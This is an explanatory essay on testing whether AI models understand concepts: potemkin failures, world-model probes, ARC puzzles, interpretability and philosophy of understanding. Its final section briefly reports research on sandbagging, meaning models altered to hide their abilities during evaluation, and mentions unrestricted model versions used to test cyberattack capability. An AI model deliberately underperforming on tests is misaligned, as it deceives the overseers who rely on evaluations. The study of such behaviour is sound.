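The results varied a lot by subject. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 each failed 78% of the generation tasks in game theory but 18% of those on psychological biases. Each model gave one answer per concept in these tasks, so each model's failure rate in a subject is based on about ten answers. The editing rate mostly reflects game theory, which supplied 630 of the 791 edits.

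### When a model disagrees with itself

A model that misapplies a concept might have a consistent but slightly wrong idea of it, or it might have no consistent idea at all. Mancoridis and colleagues tried to distinguish these cases. They had nine models generate five true and five false instances of each concept, then showed each model its own examples in a separate conversation and asked whether each was a true instance.

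They doubled these scores too, so 0 means a model always agreed with itself and 1 means it did no better than chance. The average was 0.22, or disagreement in about 11% of cases. GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61. Three models trained to reason at length before answering did much better: o1-mini scored 0.16, DeepSeek-R1 0.04 and o3-mini 0.03.

Inconsistency doesn't explain the potemkins very well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the fewest failures in generation and editing, yet it was one of the two least consistent models. Qwen2-VL failed most of its generation tasks but scored only 0.13 for inconsistency. Perhaps Qwen2-VL often had a stable but wrong idea of a concept, while Claude had a better idea and applied it unevenly.

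Mancoridis and colleagues also devised an automatic test that works for any subject. They gave a model a question from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark. If the model answered correctly, it wrote five related questions and answered them. It then graded its own answers, along with versions to which it had deliberately added a subtle error. The researchers counted a potemkin whenever the model rejected an answer it had meant to be right or accepted one it had meant to be wrong.

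The overall rate was 0.62 after doubling, so the models' grades were wrong by this standard about 31% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues call the overall rate a lower bound on potemkins. They reason that if a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the grade must be wrong, and either mistake shows a misunderstanding. The test misses wrong answers that the model then accepts.

The test's weak point is its assumption that a wrong grade reveals a misunderstanding. In one of the paper's own examples, Claude wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, correctly answered that they were third cousins, and then disagreed with that answer. A person who understands family trees could make the same mistake, especially when counting generations in a hurry. A wrong grade may also occur because the model wrote an ambiguous question or failed to introduce an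 error when told to. The test therefore gives a lower bound on how often something went wrong, but not on how often the model misunderstood the concept.

### Would people do any better?

Critics object that people, too, can define concepts they cannot apply. A student can memorise the definition of Pareto optimality the night before an exam and then fail every exercise, which is why exams include exercises. If so, a correct definition does not show understanding even in people, and a model that defines a concept but misapplies it may resemble a student who crammed.

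Mancoridis and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. In a further analysis, they required a model to define the concept and classify several examples correctly, then checked whether it could correctly answer all ten further questions about using the concept. Requiring more correct classifications improved the results only modestly. But ten out of ten is a demanding standard, because by the same reasoning as in the trial-count formula, a model with a 95% chance of answering each question correctly would get all ten right only about 60% of the time.

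The natural way to answer the critics would be to give the same tasks to people who can define the concepts, but the paper gives no human scores. Instead, it shows selected mistakes that the researchers judge nobody who understood the concept would make. Rhyming "out" with "soft" is a convincing example, but some other tasks seem hard for people too. One task can require a game with three options per player, an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes and no repeated payoffs. Many economics students would make mistakes arranging the 18 different numbers this involves.

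For the psychological biases, three psychologists judged each Reddit post, and the majority decided the official answer. If they split two to one, a model that agrees with the third psychologist counts as having misunderstood the bias, even though that psychologist presumably understands it. For every model except Llama 3.3, the published classification rates were indeed highest for this subject.

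In these experiments, a correct definition was poor evidence that the models could apply a concept. After defining a concept correctly, they got 28% to 40% of the answers wrong, depending on the task. They gave only 13 wrong definitions, so it isn't even clear that they did better on concepts they had defined correctly than on the others. If a designer's system perfectly explains when French uses *connaître*, that does not prove it will use the verb correctly. Without a human comparison, however, the experiments cannot show that the models misunderstand concepts in ways people don't.

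### Knowing and applying in 2026

The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, and nobody seems to have published a retest of the same tasks on newer ones, so the rates may be quite wrong for current systems. But more recent studies have found similar gaps between knowing a concept and applying it, and have tried to identify the cause.

Questions that make knowledge harder to apply often require more knowledge too. In *KLEAR*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two sources of difficulty. They took questions from Korean benchmarks, listed the facts and rules each one required, and had a model write new questions that needed the same knowledge but made it harder to apply. For example, an easy question might ask for the time limit for an appeal, while a harder one might describe a case to which two time limits could apply and ask which one governs it. After automatic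 and human checks, they kept 287 new questions.

For three Korean models, failures to apply knowledge rose from 37.3% of errors to 76.9% as the questions demanded more application. Because these are shares of errors, the increase could partly reflect fewer errors of knowledge. Kim and colleagues also chose difficult material. At least two of the three models had failed each source question, and a new question could pass the automatic checks only if a smaller model failed it. The figures therefore don't show how often such failures happen in ordinary use. The better evidence is that models still failed to apply the knowledge when the researchers supplied it.

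In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) studied whether models that can identify people's beliefs can also use them to predict behaviour. Suppose a shopper picks up a sealed carton of sour milk. A model might correctly answer that she doesn't know the milk is sour, yet predict that she will complain to the shop instead of paying. On similar questions, the small open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B correctly identified what a character knew or believed 99.4% of the time but predicted the character's behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time.

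Saxena and colleagues then tried to close the gap in several ways.

| Help given to Llama 3.1 8B | Behaviour predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 28.9% |
| Brief extra training on a similar question | 37.1% |
| A reminder of the character's mental state | 63.2% |
| A similar question with its answer in the prompt | 66.0% |
| Both the reminder and the extra training | 69.7% |

Saxena and colleagues warn that an improvement with help does not prove that the model already had the necessary knowledge. Some of the help may have taught it only to choose the other answer. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would have scored 50%. The unaided model did much worse than that, and reversing all its answers would have raised its score to 71.1%, higher than any result in the table.

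The improvement was also uneven. Showing Llama the similar question with its answer helped it predict behaviour, but its accuracy at judging whether the behaviour was reasonable fell from 26.2% to 14.0%. On another benchmark, there was little or no gap to begin with. On a third, one model was better at the applied questions than at recognising mental states. All three models in the study were fairly small, so the leading systems may behave differently.

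A model can also fail to apply a concept because it has to do too many things at once. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models between one and twelve instructions for a piece of writing, such as to avoid a certain letter or write exactly three paragraphs. A program checked whether each instruction was followed. With eight instructions, the models followed each one 41% of the time on average, but followed all eight only 5.7% of the time. GPT-5.5, the best model, fell below a 50% success rate at seven instructions, and twelve of the 15 models did so at three or fewer.

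Many of these failures were near misses. A model that writes 48 words when asked for 50 fails the check, but it has probably understood the instruction. Vasileva found that performance fell fastest on the instructions with the largest gap between partial credit and full success, such as those that require keeping count throughout a text. Planning before writing did not help. Correcting the text afterwards, or taking the best of five attempts, let models handle only one or two more instructions.

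This matters for the potemkin experiments because the literary generation tasks combined a technique with three other requirements. Some failures may have come from having to meet all the requirements at once rather than from misunderstanding the technique. A designer can check this by removing the extra requirements. If the system can write a haiku but not a haiku about gratitude that avoids adjectives and includes the word "nectar", it may still understand what a haiku is.

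### Asking questions at random

All keystone tests require the tester to know which misunderstandings are possible. Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, avoid this by drawing questions at random from everything the learner should be able to answer. They give each answer a score from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the answer is ridiculous. A learner understands the subject if

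average score ≥ G, and probability of a ridiculous answer ≤ R

G is the pass mark, for which they suggest 0.7. R should be low enough that ridiculous answers hardly ever happen. For example, requiring a 95% chance of no ridiculous answers in 100 questions gives (1 − R)^100 = 0.95, so R is about 0.0005, or one answer in 2,000.

The second condition can distinguish between learners with the same average score. In the number example, learners that exclude only 5 or only 9 each make one mistake in ten. The first has probably confused "5 or more" with "more than 5", but the second has a gap in its concept that is hard to explain. The framework also allows a learner to answer "I don't know", which earns a high score for an unsolved problem in mathematics but perhaps zero for 1 + 1.

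Leyton-Brown and Shoham estimate that a tester often needs about 1,000 questions to check average performance and 10,000 to check for ridiculous answers. If the learner gives no ridiculous answers, their calculation reduces to the trial-count formula, and about 5,800 questions are enough to set a limit of one in 2,000 on the rate of such answers. If a person is paid $10 to judge each answer, judging 10,000 answers costs $100,000 for each version of the model.

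The number of random questions needed does not depend on how many questions are possible. The 29 correct answers that rule out an error rate of 10%, at a 5% risk, are enough whether the concept covers ten numbers or a million. With ten numbers, it would be quicker to ask about all of them. With a million, asking 29 questions is much quicker, but the learner could still be wrong about tens of thousands of numbers. If the assumption about possible misunderstandings holds, correct answers to a keystone set show that the learner is right about every case. Random questions require no such assumption, but correct answers to them are evidence only that mistakes are rare among questions drawn in the same way.

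Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest reducing the number of questions by asking for explanations. If a learner gives its exact procedure for multiplication, the tester can check the procedure and stop asking multiplication questions. If multiplication makes up half the subject, the remaining questions then count for about twice as much in the check for ridiculous answers. This assumes that the learner always uses the procedure it describes, but GPT-4o explained a rhyme scheme correctly and then didn't follow it. Leyton-Brown and Shoham accept only unambiguous procedures, such as computer code. If the harness runs that code to produce the answers, the tester can be much more confident that the explanation describes what the system does.

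Someone also has to decide which answers are ridiculous. Leyton-Brown and Shoham would let testers classify more answers as ridiculous after seeing what the model wrote. This makes it harder for developers to tailor a model to the test, but it also lets a sceptic fail any model by calling an ordinary mistake ridiculous. As with the pass mark, the tester should fix the grading rules beforehand and apply any new ones to a fresh sample. Leyton-Brown and Shoham concluded in 2024 that language models did not, by their standard, understand any subject of much complexity. That conclusion predates the current models and was based on the earlier models' general record, not on a 10,000-question test.

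A designer can combine the two approaches. She can list the wrong rules that her system and similar ones have followed, and write the fewest questions that exclude all of them. She can also add random questions to catch misunderstandings that nobody has thought of. If the system writes *savoir* before "this lawyer" in one of the random questions, she can vary the sentence to find the rule it is following, add that rule to the list, and add a question that excludes it to the short test.

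## Testing understanding by prediction, action, explanation and construction

All of those questions have the same kind of answer, a French verb. A system that gets them right may have learned the rule for *connaître*, or it may have stored so many sentences that one of them always fits. A tester can learn more by setting several kinds of task, because a shortcut that works for one will often fail for another. *Evaluating Understanding* (Bieger and Thórisson, 2017) suggests asking the learner to predict a phenomenon, reach a goal that depends on it, explain it, and create it.

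### Models of parts and relations

Their tests are based on a theory that Thórisson and colleagues published in 2016. In this theory, a phenomenon is any group of things in the world that someone chooses to treat as a unit, such as a circuit, a tennis match or a rule of grammar. It has parts, relations between its parts, and relations to things outside it. A learner understands the phenomenon to the extent that its internal models match these parts and relations.

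Understanding comes in degrees, and a learner can have a good model of how a phenomenon relates to other things but a poor one of its insides. Most drivers, for example, know that pressing the brake pedal slows the car, but not what happens in between. Perfect understanding would cover every relation, which Bieger and Thórisson don't expect of anyone for a complicated phenomenon, because it has too many relations to the rest of the world.

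The theory gives special weight to causes. A learner that knows only that a barometer falls before a storm can predict storms quite well. But it might also try to prevent a storm by holding the needle in place, because it doesn't know whether the needle's fall causes the storm.

### Four tests of one circuit

Bieger and Thórisson's main example is a binary adder, a circuit with three inputs, A, B and C, each 0 or 1. The circuit outputs their sum as two binary digits, so 00, 01, 10 and 11 mean 0, 1, 2 and 3. It is built from logic gates. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate reverses its single input.

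To test prediction, the tester might set A to 1, B to 0 and C to 1, and expect the learner to say 2. She can also ask which inputs gave an output of 2. Three answers fit, because any one of the inputs could have been the 0. A good learner gives all three and, without other information, gives them equal probability. If the tester adds that A was 0, only one answer is left. She can also ask about one output digit given the other. If the right-hand digit is 1, the total is 1 or 3. Three combinations of inputs add up to 1 and only one adds up to 3, so there is a 25% chance that the left-hand digit is 1.

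The adder has only eight combinations of inputs, so a learner can pass all of these tests, including the backward questions, by memorising a table. Bieger and Thórisson make this harder by adding delays to the circuit, which let the tester also ask when something will happen, but they still consider prediction alone the least thorough test. A learner that fails may still have an accurate model of the circuit but be unable to reason backwards or to give more than one answer.

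In the second test, the learner has to make the circuit produce a particular result. In a simplified version of their example, input C takes three seconds to reach the gate where it combines with A and B, which arrive instantly. The result appears two seconds later. The learner controls A and B and can watch C. It must make the right-hand digit 1 at exactly six seconds, without ever setting A and B to 1 together. The digit is 1 when the total of the three inputs is odd. Because of the delays, the learner has to work backwards from six seconds to four, when the inputs combine, and then to one, when that value of C leaves for the gate. If C is 0 at one second, the learner should switch on either A or B at four seconds. If C is 1, it should leave both off.

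A learner that ignores C and always switches on A will succeed half the time if C is random, so one success is weak evidence of understanding. Practice could also teach the learner a habit that works for these delays without teaching it why the habit works. The tester can check for this by changing the delays and telling the learner the new ones. Some versions of the task are impossible. For example, if A and B were slower than C, an opponent who controlled C could change it after the learner had committed itself. A learner that understood the circuit ought to realise this.

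Explanation requires the learner to pick out what matters. Suppose input A of an AND gate is already 1, and the output changes to 1 when input B does. The output depends on both inputs, but the change in B explains the change in the output. A printout of everything the learner knows about the circuit would include this fact without identifying it as the explanation. The tester can then ask for more detail, down to the electronics, or change the situation to find the limits of the learner's model. Bieger and Thórisson suggest asking someone who can play tennis how they would play it in near-weightlessness.

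In the past, hardly any AI system could explain itself. Language models now explain anything on request, but an explanation of a circuit, for example, may come from the many explanations of circuits in the training data and have little to do with how the model produces its other answers.

For the last test, the tester gives the learner one AND gate and three NOT gates and asks it to build an OR gate. The solution is to reverse both inputs, feed them into the AND gate, and reverse the result.

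| A | B | A reversed | B reversed | AND of the reversed inputs | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

There are few ways to connect four gates, so a program that tried them all would soon find this one. The solution is also in most logic textbooks, so a learner could remember it. A learner that fails may still understand OR gates but be bad at building things.

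Bieger and Thórisson argue that a system without understanding might pass some of the tests but is unlikely to pass all four. Their argument is convincing for a learner that has practised only one kind of test, but less so for a language model, whose training data contain predictions, plans, explanations and designs for almost everything people have written about.

### Finding a way through Manhattan

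When a model produces sequences, such as moves in a game, a common prediction test is whether its next step is legal. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows how little this test can reveal. For example, suppose a game has players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because the columns are rarely full.

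They then trained networks on taxi journeys in Manhattan. Each journey listed the starting point, the destination and the compass direction of each move from one intersection to the next. The networks never saw a map. One network, trained on the shortest routes, chose a legal direction nearly every time, and 97% of the routes it planned between new pairs of places were the shortest possible.

Vafa and colleagues next added detours to the journeys. Each move the network chose had a fixed chance of being replaced by a random legal one, as when roadworks force a driver to turn. The destination always remained reachable.

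| Training routes | Valid routes with no forced moves | 1% chance per move | 10% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Random wandering | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 40 moves, so a 1% chance of a forced move at each step would disturb roughly a third of journeys. About the same share failed, which suggests that a single forced move was usually enough to ruin a journey.

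The network trained on random wandering performed much better, probably because its routes had reached every corner from many directions. It was also larger and was trained on about 30 times as many routes. But size can't be the whole explanation, because a third network, just as large and trained on 31 million slightly varied shortest routes, scored only 3% when the chance of a forced move was 10%.

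Even the wandering network didn't have an accurate map. If two routes lead to the same corner and have the same destination, the same directions should be possible afterwards. This was true of the wandering network only about half the time. When Vafa and colleagues drew the map that its routes implied, they had to include streets that ran in impossible directions and streets that passed over others. Occasional mistakes could not explain this, because a map drawn from correct routes with mistakes added at the same rate looked much more like Manhattan. By the standard of Thórisson and colleagues, the network understood the city's streets rather poorly. Testing only whether a driver using it would arrive would not have shown this, because the driver usually would.

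GPT-4 showed the same pattern. It solved every three-person seating puzzle when the clues fixed the answer, but it scored 21% on another test. This test gave it two different sets of clues that left the same arrangements possible, so it should have accepted the same further clues in both cases.

### Orbits without gravity

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of planets because he had worked out that their orbits are ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation, which also applies to falling apples and tides:

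F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

The gravitational force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns this law. They trained one on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions, and its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the true positions.

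To find out what the network's predictions were based on, Vafa and colleagues gave it a little extra training on a new task, predicting forces. A learner given only a few examples has to fill in the rest from what it already assumes about the world, so one that had worked out Newton's law should need very few examples to predict forces. This network predicted them poorly. The researchers then searched for the formula that best described its predictions in each of five samples of solar systems. They got five different formulas, none of which resembled Newton's, and three left out distance. For a comparison program trained on the true masses, velocities and positions, the search found Newton's law every time.

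The comparison program had a slight advantage because it had the masses, while the network had only positions. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but that mass is hard to infer from positions because it has almost no effect on the orbit. Some of the network's errors may therefore come from missing information.

Vafa and colleagues also studied the board game Othello, where they could see more clearly what the networks had learned instead. They trained a network to reconstruct the board from a list of moves. It often put discs in the wrong places, but the legal next moves on its board were frequently the same as on the real one. The network had recovered about as much of the board as it needed to predict the next move.

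In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute the failure with orbits to the set-up. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, so at the start of training it had no representation of position 3,000 as next to position 3,001. Even after training, its internal numbers represented positions only roughly, and a network that can't measure distance can't find a law that depends on it. When Liu and colleagues gave their networks ordinary numbers and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up, the networks learned to fit ellipses. When they also restricted a network to the last few positions, its internal numbers came to represent forces. This makes sense because, over short intervals, Newton's laws determine a planet's next position from its current and previous ones, while fitting an ellipse takes a longer stretch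 of the orbit.

So the first network's failure did not show that networks of this type cannot learn the law. But Liu and colleagues used simpler data, with one planet and the same sun throughout, and they knew which law they were looking for. Someone using a network to discover an unknown law would not know how much of the past to leave out of its input.

Their two successful kinds of network could both continue an orbit, one by fitting an ellipse, as Kepler would have, and the other more as Newton would have. A tester who asked only for the planet's next position might never notice the difference. A better question is what happens if the sun suddenly loses half its mass, because the ellipse that fitted the orbit so far would no longer predict the planet's path.

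### Right answers from unintended rules

ConceptARC is a collection of puzzles about simple ideas such as "inside and outside" or "top and bottom". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked three models to state the rule as well as produce the grid. They judged by hand whether each rule was the intended one, a different one that still fitted the examples, or wrong.

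In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the number that stood for each colour, and remove the first two. The rule fitted the examples but gave the wrong answer for the new grid. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 looked for the least common colours and took the one with the second-lowest colour number, which happened to give the right answer.

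OpenAI's o3 got 75.6% of the grids right when it received them as text and could run programs, compared with 73% for people. About 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule. The figure was about the same for Gemini, 19% for Claude and 7% for people, although Beger and colleagues couldn't classify about 19% of the rules that people gave with correct answers. People also saw the grids as pictures, so the numbers used for colours in the text version couldn't mislead them. Nobody has tested whether people would use the same shortcuts if they read the grids as numbers.

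When the models received the puzzles as pictures, they stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. The accuracy of o3's grids fell to 29.2%, but the model stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles. Gemini got 5.8% of the grids right and stated the intended rule for 23.5%. The models had often understood the rule but failed to draw the result, partly because they misjudged the size of the grid. A designer who saw only the grids would try to teach the models rules they often already understood.

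A few examples always fit many rules, and these examples don't rule out an order among colours, so an unintended rule is not necessarily a mistake. But the study does show that some correct answers came from rules that would fail on other puzzles about the same idea. It also shows that one explanation is weak evidence, because when Beger and colleagues ran part of the test three times, a rule kept the same classification in all three runs only about 55% of the time.

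### Using one rule in five ways

*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) comes closest to giving current models all four tests. It set five tasks for each of 400 well-known puzzles of the same general type. The model had to write a program that carries out the puzzle's rule, judge whether each of five new pairs of grids follows it, make up a pair of its own, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting one. Working backwards is the same test as asking for the adder's inputs when the output is 2, and any starting grid that leads to the finished one counts as correct. Making up a pair is a modest test of construction.

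The five models got 63% to 89% of the puzzles right in the ordinary way but passed all five tasks on only 21% to 58%. GPT-5.4 solved one puzzle but failed all five other tasks on it. Models also often contradicted a rule they had correctly written as a program, which resembles the potemkins of the previous section.

Some of the drop would occur even if the five tasks were unrelated, because a model with an 85% chance of passing each one would pass all five only 44% of the time. Chance also affects which puzzles a model passes. GPT-5.4 passed all five tasks on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but on only 146 puzzles in both runs. The researchers mostly used settings that limit how long a model reasons, so the models could probably have done better.

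However, developers had probably trained most of these models on the public puzzles. On 50 new puzzles that the researchers made by hand, the models passed all five tasks only 1% to 8% of the time. These scores are very low, but they can't be compared with human performance because nobody measured how people do on all five tasks. The team only checked, before keeping a puzzle, that at least one colleague could solve it in the ordinary way.

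### When the explanation differs from the computation

In the earlier ConceptARC study, Beger and colleagues found that a model's stated rule matched its grid in over 90% of the cases they examined. This doesn't prove that the rule produced the grid, because finding that out requires looking inside the model.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of internal features estimated the size of the sum. Another group worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95. But when asked how it had found the answer, the model described the method children learn at school: add the 6 and the 9, carry the 1, and then add the tens.

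The model's explanation is good as a lesson in addition. The model probably learned it from people's written explanations of sums, separately from learning to add. It would mislead only someone who wanted to know where the model's own additions were likely to go wrong. People are not much better at explaining how they add, and hardly anyone can say how they know that 6 and 9 make 15.

### What the inside of a network adds

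Researchers understand arithmetic most completely in much smaller networks. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how one of them adds two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and gives the remainder after division by 113. This is like adding hours on a clock, where five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. The network had learned to turn each number into an angle, like a position on a clock face, then combine the angles and read off the result.

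On an ordinary clock face, each hour is 30 degrees. Nine o'clock is at 270 degrees and five hours is another 150, which makes 420, or one full turn and 60 degrees. That is 2 o'clock. The network worked with sines and cosines of the angles, using a rule from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

Here a and b are the two numbers, and w is the angle for each step round the clock. The network then favoured the answer c for which cos(w(a + b − c)) was largest. A cosine is largest at zero degrees, so the correct c gives the largest value. The network used several values of w at once, which made the right answer stand out more clearly from its neighbours. When the researchers removed the parts that carried these angles, the network could no longer add, but removing the rest did not harm its performance.

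A tester could ask all 12,769 (113 × 113) possible questions, but a stored table of answers would get the same perfect score as the clock. The network was trained on less than a third of the pairs, so its success on the rest was already good evidence that it had learned more than a table of the training pairs, and examining its internal workings showed what else it had learned.

Larger models seem less tidy. Vafa and colleagues cite Nikankin and colleagues (2024), who found that arithmetic inside a language model looked like a "bag of heuristics", meaning many partial rules. One rule might make answers in a certain range more likely and another might make even numbers more likely, and the model gives the right answer when enough rules support it. Claude's method for 36 + 59 lies between this and the clock, because it has two partial rules that fit together well.

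An AI system can get the same score on a set of sums whether it uses a table, a clock or a bag of partial rules. A designer who knows which one her system uses knows what to test next. If it uses a bag of rules, she should look for sums where the rules disagree or where few of them apply.

White-box evidence is usually much weaker than in the clock network. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles, each with ten test grids, and studied the internal numbers of Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model. They compared puzzles that share an operation, such as moving or recolouring objects, with puzzles that don't. In the layer with the clearest pattern, the puzzle with the same operation was the closer match 73.4% of the time, against 50% by chance. For a shared concept, such as "inside and outside", the figure was 64.5%. Visual similarity explained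 little of the result for operations, which fell only to 71.6% when the researchers compared puzzles that looked alike. But the researchers did not alter the internal numbers to see whether the answers changed, so the model may not use this pattern at all.

The model's answers suggest that many of its rules were partial. It solved at least one of the ten grids in 93% of puzzles and all ten in only 23%. If its failures had been random, it would have solved all ten about 1% of the time, so it must have had a dependable rule for some puzzles. It may have lacked one for the others partly because it saw too few examples. A small network that Mondorf and colleagues trained from scratch fully solved 2% of the puzzles after seeing three examples of each, and 58% after seeing 24.

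### What people mean by understanding

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, describes two natural reactions to results like these. Some people ask how a model could do so well without understanding anything, while others ask how it could fail so badly if it understood. He thinks the two sides largely talk past each other because they haven't agreed on what understanding is.

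His own account, like that of Thórisson and colleagues, is about how a system is organised inside. On this account, a system understands some property of a thing if it has an internal model that captures real regularities, has parts that correspond to the thing in a stable way, and supports reliable predictions. In the clock network, the angles correspond to the numbers, and the same few steps work for every sum. A system that has only memorised its examples has no understanding, and most systems fall somewhere between that and full understanding.

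Freeborn argues that today's networks often understand in this sense, but that their understanding is usually "fractured". They tend to have many fragments that each work locally, rather than the few general principles a scientist would want, and their internal quantities often don't match the ones that matter in the world. The taxi network fits this description well. He mostly leaves language models aside because he thinks they raise two questions that need different evidence: whether they understand language, and whether understanding language gives them an understanding of the world.

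A second tradition defines understanding only in terms of behaviour. According to *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026), researchers who build language software have mostly taken this approach, counting a system as understanding language if it can do tasks that people believe require such understanding. Leyton-Brown and Shoham's definition, which uses an average score and a limit on ridiculous answers, is also behavioural. It has the great advantage that a tester can apply the same standard to a person and a machine without examining how either works internally.

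The standard objection to testing understanding by behaviour is an imaginary machine, named Blockhead after the philosopher Ned Block, that has a sensible reply stored for every possible conversation. It would behave as if it understood while only looking things up. Nobody could build it, because there are far too many possible conversations. The objection therefore matters less the larger the phenomenon is. An adder with eight combinations of inputs needs only a small table, so behaviour can't rule out that a system is using one. A table covering the whole of French law would be too large to store, so a system that passes many varied tests on it must have found some way to compress what it knows.

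Other philosophers think that no test of this kind could establish understanding. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the classic argument to John Searle's Chinese Room of 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a book of rules that tell him which symbols to send out in reply to the symbols that come in. People outside think they are talking to someone who understands Chinese, but he doesn't understand a word. If Searle is right, passing all four tests would not prove that a machine understands, and neither would finding the rules inside it, since the man follows rules too. The best-known reply is that the man is only part of the system, and the room as a whole might understand Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book and still not understand Chinese.

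Stevan Harnad put the difficulty differently in 1990, arguing that someone who tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese will only ever get from one unknown symbol to another. At some point, words have to connect to something outside language, such as seeing things or handling them. In a more recent version, an octopus listens in on messages between two people and learns to imitate them without ever having encountered the things they write about. These arguments are strongest against a model that has learned only from text. They are weaker against a learner that can switch the adder's inputs and watch its outputs, because it deals directly with the thing it is supposed to understand.

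*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) rejects the search for a hidden property. Drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein, who thought that the meaning of words lies in how people use them, it argues that whether a system understands depends on the conditions under which people treat something as meaningful. On this view, the angles inside the clock network could not settle whether it understands addition, though a designer could still use them to predict which sums it will get right.

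## Why a score may not show what the learner can do

However testers define understanding, they have to infer it from answers, and a wrong answer can have several causes. Bieger and colleagues name three: the learner lacked the skill or knowledge, misunderstood the instruction, or did not care to do well. For a machine, not caring means that its behaviour served an aim other than the one being scored.

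Linguists distinguish competence, which is what a speaker knows or can do, from performance, which is what the speaker does on a particular occasion. A barrister who muddles a sentence because she is tired still knows English. A test records only performance, so every claim about a learner's competence is an inference.

### Why a learner failed

Suppose the designer tells the translation system to "keep legal terms consistent", and it leaves "affidavit" in English in 60 of 100 headnotes, although the court wants *déclaration sous serment*. The system may never have learned the French term. It may have taken "keep" to mean "leave untranslated". Or its training may have rewarded it for staying close to the original, and this outweighed the instruction.

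The designer can separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time and translating the same headnotes again.

| Change | If it lacks the French term | If it misread the instruction | If it has another aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the instruction: "translate every legal term into French" | No better | Better | Little better |
| Change the incentive: each term left in English costs a point | No better | Probably better | Better |
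| Train it briefly on the task format, using only easy terms such as "judge" | No better | Better | Little better |

A designer can distinguish a missing skill from a misread instruction by rewording the instruction, and from a different aim by changing the incentive. Changing the incentive does not distinguish a misreading from a different aim, because announcing the penalty also makes the instruction clearer. The designer can use the brief training to distinguish those two, because a system that misread the instruction learns its meaning from the examples, while a system with a different aim already understood it.

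The three problems are rarely this easy to tell apart in real results, because training can change both what a system aims at and what it understands, and a system may have all three at once.

Elicitation is the effort to draw out a learner's best performance. A tester can provide clearer instructions, worked examples, better tools, more time to reason or brief training. A low score after little elicitation is weak evidence about competence, as GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 under two harnesses illustrate. But too much elicitation can teach the learner the skill the tester wants to measure. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, training on a single correct demonstration restored the full performance of models that researchers had altered to hide their ability. The same training sometimes improved unaltered models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding its ability.

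How much elicitation a test needs depends on what the tester wants to know. The registrar should test the system with the instructions her clerks will use, because skills that only an expert can draw out are no use to her. Someone who wants to know whether a model could help with a cyberattack needs the most thorough elicitation available, since an attacker may try just as hard. Refusals are a particular problem for this kind of test because a scorer will count them as failures. This is presumably one reason OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol as well as the ordinary one.

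### Why a learner succeeded

A right answer is just as ambiguous. The learner may have the skill, but it may also have seen the answer before, used a shortcut that happens to work on this test, or satisfied the scorer without doing the task.

There is a serious risk that the court's system was trained on the test answers, because courts publish their translations and developers train models on text from the internet. Researchers use the term "contamination" for the presence of test questions or answers in the training data. Outsiders can seldom search the training data, so they look for signs of contamination in the scores.

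One method is to write fresh questions. The designer can compare the system's score on old headnotes with its score on headnotes that the court published after training ended. If the system has memorised a fraction c of the old answers and gets a fraction a of unfamiliar ones right, its scores will be

old score = c + (1 − c)a

fresh score = a

Solving for c gives

c = (old score − fresh score) / (1 − fresh score)

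If the system scores 85% on the old headnotes and 70% on the fresh ones, c is 0.15/0.30, or 50%. A 15-point gap can therefore mean that the system has memorised half the test, because it would have got most of the memorised answers right anyway. With 200 headnotes in each set, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 7 to 23 points, so the estimate of c is very rough.

The calculation assumes that the two sets are equally hard. The designer can check this by giving both to people, or to an older system whose training ended before the court published either set. If the people or the older system also do worse on the fresh headnotes, at least part of the gap exists because those headnotes are harder.

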